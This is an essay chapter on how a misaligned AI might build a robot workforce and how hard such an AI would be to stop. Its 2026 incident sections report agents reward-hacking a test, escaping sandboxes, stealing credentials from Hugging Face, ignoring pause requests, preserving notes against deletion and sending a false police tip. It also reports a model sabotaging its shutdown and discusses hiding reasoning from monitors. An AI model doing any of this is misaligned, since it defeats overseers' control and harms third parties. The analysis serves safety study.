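The time needed to build a robot workforce depends mainly on how fast the number of robots doubles. If there are *S* robots at first and their number doubles in time *d*, reaching *N* robots takes *d* × log₂(*N*/*S*).

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Adding the much smaller numbers from earlier years gives a stock of roughly 20,000 at the end of 2025. Reaching 20 million, the low end of Cotra's "tens of millions", would take almost exactly ten doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach one million, 20 million and one billion robots at different growth rates. A billion is the upper end of what Lee had in mind.

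| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years to 1 million | Years to 20 million | Years to 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | Humanoid output, 2022–2025 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 13 |
| 12 months | Robot economy in *AI 2027* | 5.6 | 10 | 16 |
| 33 months | Drones, 2022–2025 | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| 98 months | Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 46 | 81 | 127 |

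The initial number of robots matters much less than how quickly that number doubles. Starting with ten times as many robots would save only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if the number doubles every 12 months.

Denain and Rivière do not trust the six-month figure, because companies have bought most humanoids for research or publicity and growth is easy from such a small base. A shortage of parts would also slow growth. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the current world supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became useful and demand soared at the end of 2027, they thought output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million was plausible. At 10 million a year, the world would have 20 million humanoids by the end of 2032.

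An AI could overcome a shortage of factories. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Ford took eight to ten months to convert one in Kentucky to electric vehicles. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots, as governments converted civilian factories to make weapons in wartime. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber output grew more than 4.6-fold a year, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years, even with government money.

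Denain and Rivière assumed that people would run the expansion. The 12-month doubling time describes a later stage, when robots build more robots. The *AI 2027* team reasoned that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is shaky because other companies mine the metal and make most of the parts, and the factory produces cars instead of more factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from data on American industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains how economists can include suppliers by taking tables of what each industry buys from the others and replacing the human labour in them with chips and robots. This method is better, but it assumes that robots can do all the work.

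Lee's main worry was that robots would break down. If robots build their own replacements, wear slows the growth of their stock. Without wear, a stock that doubles every 12 months grows at a continuous rate of about 0.69 a year. If robots last *L* years on average, the net rate is 0.69 − 1/*L*. A five-year life raises the doubling time to 17 months. A two-year life raises it to 43 months, and growth from 20,000 to 20 million robots then takes 36 years instead of ten. Robots that lasted less than about 17 months would wear out faster than they could replace themselves.

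Human workers could speed up the early stages. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over, by making workers about twice as productive, running companies three times as well and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. These factors multiply to 12, so the tenfold estimate is rounded down. In the story told in *AI 2027*, the AI economy grows this way at first, so demand for human workers rises shortly before it collapses.

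### What robots and drones can do alone

The number of robots produced is a poor measure of what they can do. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. That is nearly three million a month, compared with the million a month in *AI 2027*.

Industrial robots do much more useful work, usually in places people have set up for them. About 4.7 million were operating in factories in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make other robots since 2001, and has run some production unsupervised for up to a month. People still bring in materials and fix what breaks. Lee expects this pattern to spread, because a machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and more reliable than a humanoid, and a person can do the awkward 1% of the work.

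The humanoid robot company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. This was real production work, but it was a single repetitive task. Robots in private homes face much more variety. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

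Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits humanoid robots. Cotra mostly blames their "brains", which could improve quickly as AI does. Lee points to the cost of repairs and to the hands, which have far fewer touch sensors than ours. He also recalled writing six years earlier about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but were still far from common even though the company had grown a great deal. If Cotra is right, new software could make thousands of existing robots useful very quickly. The problems Lee describes would take longer to solve because engineers would have to redesign the robots and test how long they last.

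Cotra also thought that robots might not be the first route to self-sufficiency. A superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, much like the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's 2008 story. Such machines would avoid the shortage of gears and hands, but it is still uncertain whether anyone could invent them quickly.

Drones are further along as weapons than robots are as workers. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière. The war in Ukraine pushed production of small piloted attack drones above 2 million a year, and that production began in workshops rather than ordinary factories. On some models, a person chooses the target and software guides the drone for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Reports of drones choosing their own targets are rarer.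 In 2021, United Nations investigators described a drone in Libya that was programmed to attack without a connection to its operator, but it is unclear whether it killed anyone that way.

Even a fully autonomous attack drone could not keep a data centre running. Drones also depend on people, because soldiers charge, arm and repair them, and the factories that make them need workers and imported parts. An AI that took control of a large drone fleet might therefore be able to kill many people, or threaten a government, years before it could run a data centre without electricians and other human workers.

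### Would trade serve an AI better than conflict?

Some economists and AI writers think an AI would have a reason to keep people alive even after it could manage without them. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 20 repairs in a day, while a person can make one design or two repairs. The AI gives up five designs for each repair it makes, but the person gives up only half a design. If the AI trades the person one design for each repair, it gains four designs each time, and the person gets two designs a day instead of one. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are imperfect substitutes for AIs, so they could specialise and trade with them. Human wages might even rise, since people would own some of the AIs and spend the profits on things that other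 people make.

People also often leave weaker creatures alone, or protect them when they are useful. Humans could wipe out honeybees but take care of them because they pollinate crops. Even the stronger side loses something in a fight, and an AI that could take everything might find it easier to get its energy elsewhere.

The usual reply to the argument from comparative advantage is the example of horses. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that the principle never guaranteed they would escape the glue factory. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage shows who should do which job to produce the most, but does not guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on. Econlib's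 *AI and Comparative Advantage* is more optimistic about people and AI working together, but also accepts that the theory does not settle how they would share the gains.

In the example, a person's two repairs save the AI ten designs a day, so it would never give more than ten designs a day in exchange. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead run a machine that makes 50 designs a day, the AI would gain more by taking the land than by trading. Something similar happened to horses, which had no legal rights to prevent it. People have legal rights and own the land, but both protections depend on courts and police that an AI has not taken over. The argument for trade is therefore strongest while people can still do things that machines cannot, or can still defend what they own.

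While a misaligned AI still needs human workers, people might try to make a lasting agreement with it. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, one reader suggested that a misaligned AI with two rivals might do better by siding with humanity in return for 80% of the future's resources than by splitting everything three ways with the other AIs. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not enforce such a deal or check that a superintelligence was keeping to it, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful. This objection is weaker while the AI still needs human workers, because they could stop work if it broke the deal.

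## July to December 2026: agents leave a test environment, and plans for stopping them

An AI that needs years to build a robot workforce also needs people not to stop it during that time. Events in the second half of 2026 showed how well its developers might be able to stop it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got onto the internet without permission. Without being told to attack a real company, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

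### A break-in that started with missing files

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to stop a model from affecting anything outside. In cybersecurity tests, it also turns off some safeguards to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May.

On 8 May an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. The documents it needed were online, and it had no internet access. It tried to get online and failed. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal system, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and soon they were using the system as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed, but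 the managers who handled incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI had two more chances to catch the problem. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, but the people on duty advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the internal system and crashed it. OpenAI repaired the system, unintentionally wiping the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

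Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July.

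Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. OpenAI found that the agents had also used stolen credentials on four other platforms. About a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure needed rebuilding, according to Paubox, a company that sells email security. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

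Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent system had broken in, but it did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's staff found the agents after an alert about unusual activity on the company's own network. A day later they discovered that the agents held the same credentials that Hugging Face's intruder had stolen. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

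The activity that set off the alert was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that weekend, the two companies might have taken longer to discover that they were investigating the same event.

### The agents wanted to pass a test

OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. Some agents suspected that Hugging Face might hold the answers, so they looked there.

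Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in any of OpenAI's earlier attempts. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to think for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. They rarely gave up, and as legitimate approaches ran out they tried riskier ones.

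The agents did not need the attack to cheat. The outside investigators found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. But some agents had read about the test online and thought the scorer would reject a right answer unless they had found it in the approved way. They spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make.

Some of the agents recognised that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. One reasoned that it was attacking an unrelated company, that this was arguably unauthorised, and that it still had a goal to reach. Another paused over the same concern, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

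This fits the definition of misalignment used for the coin-collecting agent, which competently pursued something its makers did not want. The cause was similar too. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during it, because some of the cheating had earned a reward.

OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. This suggests that the test conditions contributed a great deal to the attacks. But even a low rate could produce many attacks if a company runs enormous numbers of agents. If one run in ten attempted an attack under test conditions and one in a thousand did so under ordinary conditions, a million ordinary runs would still produce a thousand attempts.

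### How far the agents got along the chain

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can gain access beyond the host. Before July, the evidence for this link came mostly from laboratory tests and from what human hackers can do. In July, a group of agents got past the defences of two technology companies, one of which had built the agents and knew they were good at hacking.

The July incident is much weaker evidence that an AI could survive without its makers. The agents' programs ran on other companies' servers, but the models directing those programs ran on OpenAI's chips throughout. OpenAI describes stolen passwords, code and data, but not stolen model weights. When the company cut off the computing, the agents had nowhere else to run. Replication tests such as RepliBench examine whether an AI can copy a large model to rented hardware and pay for the hardware. The July agents had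 no need to try this, because OpenAI was supplying the computing their models ran on.

The agents did not need money or human helpers either, because they used other people's accounts and one another's discoveries. Some looked for weaknesses, while others searched for passwords or organised the work.

Karnofsky's critics had doubted that copies of a model would act together, but a great many did here, although OpenAI had given them separate tasks and no permission to communicate. OpenAI thinks they learned to do this in training, where it rewards agents for using an official tool to work together on a shared task. But some agents got in each other's way, and one group ignored requests to pause. Nearly all of them were trying to pass the same test, and an alliance would be harder to form between AIs from rival companies or between copies whose tasks conflict.

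It is harder to say whether the agents were seeking power. Some stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access because the group might find them useful. Carlsmith's argument predicts this behaviour, since access helps with almost any goal. Here, though, the goal was a test score, and OpenAI found that nearly all the agents' attempts at deception were aimed at the automated scorer. There was little evidence that they were trying to fool people.

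In another incident, agents came closer to planning for a shutdown. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the old German wiki that OpenAI agents took over earlier in the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Some of the posts discussed how to preserve information in case individual agents were terminated. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", which put it near the end of the deletion order. The backup was of notes, not of the agent itself.

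Nobody suffered physical harm. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. But damaging a company's equipment takes more than getting into its network. The people who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 had first spent months inside the power companies' networks. The July agents were inside Hugging Face for a few days and were looking for answers to a test.

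### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

By July there had been several warnings that agents could get out of their test environments. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Mythos model gained access it was not supposed to have, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed him. METR had concluded in June that agents at the leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. On 20 July, a day before it admitted its part in the attack, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a different model, built for long tasks, after failures that its tests had not predicted. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to fix the holes.

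OpenAI had not foreseen the scale of the escapes. It had treated each one as a fault to repair, and had not expected agents in separate tests to find one another and share what they learned.

People disagree about whether the main lesson concerns AI or ordinary security. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what we should expect from much more powerful models if a company cannot contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed. She used to audit systems like those in nuclear plants, where engineers physically disconnect critical computers from the internet.

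Both are right about July. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which takes skill, but they could reach those weaknesses only because OpenAI had left a connection in place for convenience. Physically disconnecting the test environment would probably have stopped them. But agents need a connection to do most of what companies want them for, so disconnection is much more practical for a laboratory test than for a product.

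### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic found that its own models had also attacked real systems, but for a different reason. It searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. One outside partner had built all of these tests.

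An AI in this position can do damage without wanting anything its makers would object to, because it believes that no real people are affected. The cases are therefore poor evidence of misalignment, but they may be better evidence about accidents. If testers asked a model to attack an imaginary water company and connected it to a real one by mistake, the attack could harm the people drinking the water even though the model meant no harm.

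On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. These actions were harder to attribute to a faulty setup than those disclosed earlier, because in most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

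In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This incident shows more directly than any other in 2026 how text from a data centre could cause physical events, because detectives who believed the tip might have gone to an innocent person's door. The spam filter that prevented this was set up to deal with people who waste police time.

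Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed their training methods, because a model that learns by trial and error may learn that breaking a rule helps it succeed. Anthropic has since built a program that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or getting online unexpectedly. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

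### When "just turn it off" works

The idea of switching off a dangerous machine dates back to at least 1951, when Turing imagined in a BBC radio talk that people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He still thought that their abilities would humble us.

The objection that people could turn a misaligned AI off is a good one if the AI runs in one place, under one owner who knows what it is doing, because no program can run without electricity. OpenAI turned its agents off in July. In the early hours of 20 July, the day after the alert, its staff disabled the message board and removed the administrator accounts that the agents had created.

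Shutting down the research model and closely related models took OpenAI more than a week, even though it owned all the computers and had every reason to hurry. Staff had to find every place where the models were running. On 23 July they reported that they had shut them all down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

A second escape tested the improvements OpenAI made after the first. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot, apparently to help with a research task. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

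OpenAI has since said that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Hugging Face attack involved roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. At that rate, a model would take about three actions in 35 seconds.

| Response | Time until the activity stops | Actions at the July rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August target: alert in 30 minutes, then 30 minutes to investigate | Up to 1 hour | 290 |
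| What happened on 20 September | About 2 hours 50 minutes | 820 |
| A 35-second halt, if the alert again took 15 minutes | Just under 16 minutes | 75 |

The September agent did far less than this because it was working alone and was only trying to ask questions. For a group as busy as the one in July, nearly all of the remaining delay would be the time taken to notice the problem, and making the halt instantaneous would prevent about three actions.

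Stopping such agents therefore depends on detecting them early. The July agents were fairly easy to detect because they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read that reasoning, would have caught them more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. An AI with more strategic awareness would have reason to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, or to behave well until it had become hard to stop. Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

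### When it stops working

Switching off an AI gets harder when it runs in many places. Suppose that copies are running at 100 sites with different owners, and that the authorities have a 95% chance of finding and closing each site, independently of the others. The chance that they close all 100 is about 0.6%. Even with a 99.9% chance at each site, they would miss at least one about a tenth of the time. How much that matters depends on what the remaining copies can do. A single hidden copy on 16 chips may never be more than a nuisance for the police, but it would include a complete file of the AI's weights, which anyone with more chips could use to run more copies.

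No AI is known to have spread itself in this way. People spread AI themselves by building it into their work, which is the more immediate difficulty. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. One insurer put the direct losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion. The crash was accidental, but it gives some idea of the disruption that withdrawing a widely used AI system without notice would cause.

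Even at a cost of $5.4 billion, switching off a model makes sense if leaving it on has more than about a 0.5% chance of causing the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But nobody will know what that chance is. An official who acts at 0.5% will be wrong 199 times out of 200, at $5.4 billion each time, and will probably soon lose the job.

The British sociologist David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980. People can easily control a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know why they should, and by the time they know, they depend on it. OpenAI's research model was relatively easy to stop because no customer used it, yet staff let the tests continue after the alert in June. The decision would be much harder for a model that was handling hospital records and running warehouses.

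People also have to know which computer to turn off. For five days after its announcement, Hugging Face could not publicly say whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents at any moment, thought it might be a victim too. If the attack had hit a military network, officials might have spent those days suspecting a foreign government.

An AI might also resist being shut down. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told OpenAI's o3 model to let itself be shut down during a series of maths problems, but in 7 runs out of 100 it sabotaged the shutdown program. It most likely did this to finish the problems. Like the July agents' behaviour, this shows that a model doesn't need to fear death to interfere with its shutdown, and that any task it can't finish once switched off may be enough.

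These difficulties reinforce one another. Copies in many places are harder to trace, and the more useful the copies are, the more certain people will want to be before shutting them down. An AI that stayed in one data centre but ran half the economy might be less likely to be shut down than one hiding on a thousand rented chips.

### OpenAI's brakes

In response to the events of July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new safeguards made its research much slower and more expensive. The monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it covers.

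These measures were not enough, as Kahn (2026) observed in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, after the September escape. OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it fixed the fault. It also decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

OpenAI described its current approach on 18 November. Its research models now train without live internet access, and teams of its own models regularly try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. If the system that carries out halt orders becomes unavailable, the research models stop producing output. This addresses the kind of failure that let the September agent keep running. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible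 to breach. The strictest isolation ends once a model passes its safety review, when employees start using it with access to the internet and the company's systems.

Much of the plan depends on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

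OpenAI would eventually like each major training run to have a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough to go ahead. Regulators already expect safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that matching the rigour of those industries will be difficult because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

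OpenAI is not obliged to keep pausing. In its published safety policy, it promises to halt further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the policy is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) explained in July, and the company judges for itself whether a model has reached that level. In August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking. It tightened security and allowed some of the training to continue.

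On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company wanted all leading developers to agree on levels of AI ability that none of them would exceed without proven safeguards. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. The first check would be whether people can still monitor a model well enough. The proposal does not yet specify the first level or how a developer would pass the check.

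### What governments have prepared

American law did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. California and New York have passed laws on serious AI incidents, but Booth found that they apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The attack fell well short of those thresholds. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's original version would have covered it. Governments that hear only about near-catastrophes will have little practice in responding when a catastrophe happens. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped from tests in at least 80 incidents, and asked a court to order better safeguards.

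A 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues divides emergency planning for a loss of control into detecting it, passing the warning to people who can act on it, and containing the damage. They found that governments and companies did not share a definition of loss of control. The events of July 2026 supported their concern about passing on warnings. OpenAI had the relevant information by late May, but it took almost two months to reach the people who could use it.

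In other RAND exercises, participants played senior American officials during a large cyberattack that an AI might have carried out. Their choices depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible. A threat of retaliation may deter a foreign government but would not deter a program with no territory, and cutting off computing power does little against a human army.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who had led RAND's extinction study, considered three last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the whole internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He doubted that any of them would work reliably, and all could do enormous harm. Shutting down the internet would mean coordinating tens of thousands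 of separately run networks, and the people doing so would be using the internet to talk to one another. The poor options for stopping an AI after it has spread are a good argument for spending money on detection.

The US government's main step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and leading AI developers signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

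An outside auditor might well have asked why staff let the tests continue after the June alert. The accord is most useful when one company owns the computers and can still find every copy of an AI, which is also when switching it off already works best. The deadlines are voluntary commitments, so a company that misses one will not have broken the law. They also leave open who would have the authority to shut down a model that many companies were running, and who would pay for the disruption if the alarm were false.

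## September to December 2026: the dispute over how likely it is

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Six weeks later, one employee reached a much larger audience.

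### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next evening.

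Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

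Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned some equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that it might later. His resignation is good evidence that people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, but he revealed no new facts about what AI can do.

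Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Other people asked how AI would kill everyone. ABC News reported that Coxon admitted he needed to work on explaining this, and wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". This may be because nobody can predict the plan of an AI much cleverer than they are, or because nobody knows a method that would work.

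### Amodei's warning about a swarm

In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged people to avoid "doomerism", which he said included thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, he asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thought this botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

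Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic.

The attack was one of several incidents. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported that researchers had found at least ten websites besides the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. Researchers had also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public library of software. These findings make it more likely that a later swarm would misbehave too. They are weaker support for the 6–12 month timeline, which depends on how quickly hacking ability grows and whether defenders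 improve at the same time.

Amodei described what a swarm might be *able* to do, and he called it a worry, not a forecast. If September 2027 passes without an attack, he could still have been right about the ability.

Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step, which does not require it to slow any training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them.

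### From a botnet to physical harm

Security experts were divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin (*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, 2026) that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to break into only a few widely used software providers. The 2017 NotPetya attack is a precedent, as it began with an update to accounting software used in Ukraine and spread around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, so Amodei's "hundreds of billions" would be at least 20 times as much.

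Taking over the entire internet would be much harder. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called it nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many separate networks running different technology. This variety would be a bigger obstacle than speed. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but that was only about 75,000 machines, because they all had to have the same fault. Unlike Slammer, a swarm of agents could look for a new fault in each different system it reached, but each search would take computing power.

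Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought the need for computing power gave defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but a swarm needs a capable model, which runs either on a developer's chips, where the developer can cut it off, or on chips that somebody has to pay for. Lee's argument is strong for the agents themselves but weaker for the simple programs they might leave on hijacked machines, which could keep doing damage after the developer shut down the model.

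Most of the damage in Amodei's scenario would be to businesses, but some could be physical. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) estimated that attacks that locked American hospitals out of their computers killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled patients from 2016 to 2021. An attack on thousands of hospitals at once could kill many more, particularly if ambulances had nowhere else to take people.

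Even so, a botnet would supply only part of what the supercomputer scenario needs. It would give an AI access to many computers and perhaps stolen money. The AI could use it to physically harm people only where the hijacked computers control machinery or people depend on them for urgent care. A botnet would not replace the workers who keep the power on. If the AI disabled the internet, it would also lose its easiest way to pay and instruct people.

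### What the critics said

Greg Notch of the security company Expel told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the ideas would become reality. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade studies hackers at the security company SentinelOne and advises OpenAI on severe risks. He told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the arguments "don't really hold water" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help recruit certain kinds of people.

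Amodei (2026) confirmed part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. But a warning can benefit a company and still be true. Guerrero-Saade's expertise is more relevant to whether a botnet could spread than to why Hubinger expects extinction.

The writer Andrew Sharp argued in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that the public should treat AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong", rather than as scientific authorities. He also questioned the physical routes to harm. Making a biological weapon, he argued, is very difficult in practice. Launching a nuclear missile takes several people, and even Russia's semi-automatic "dead hand" system reportedly needs a human to activate it. Banks keep offline backups, so an attacker could not easily erase everyone's records.

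The RAND study reached similar conclusions about nuclear launches, at least for now, but could not rule out a pathogen. Sharp's bank example shows why a single attack might do no lasting damage, but it is less relevant to an AI that people trust, because that AI might be managing the backups.

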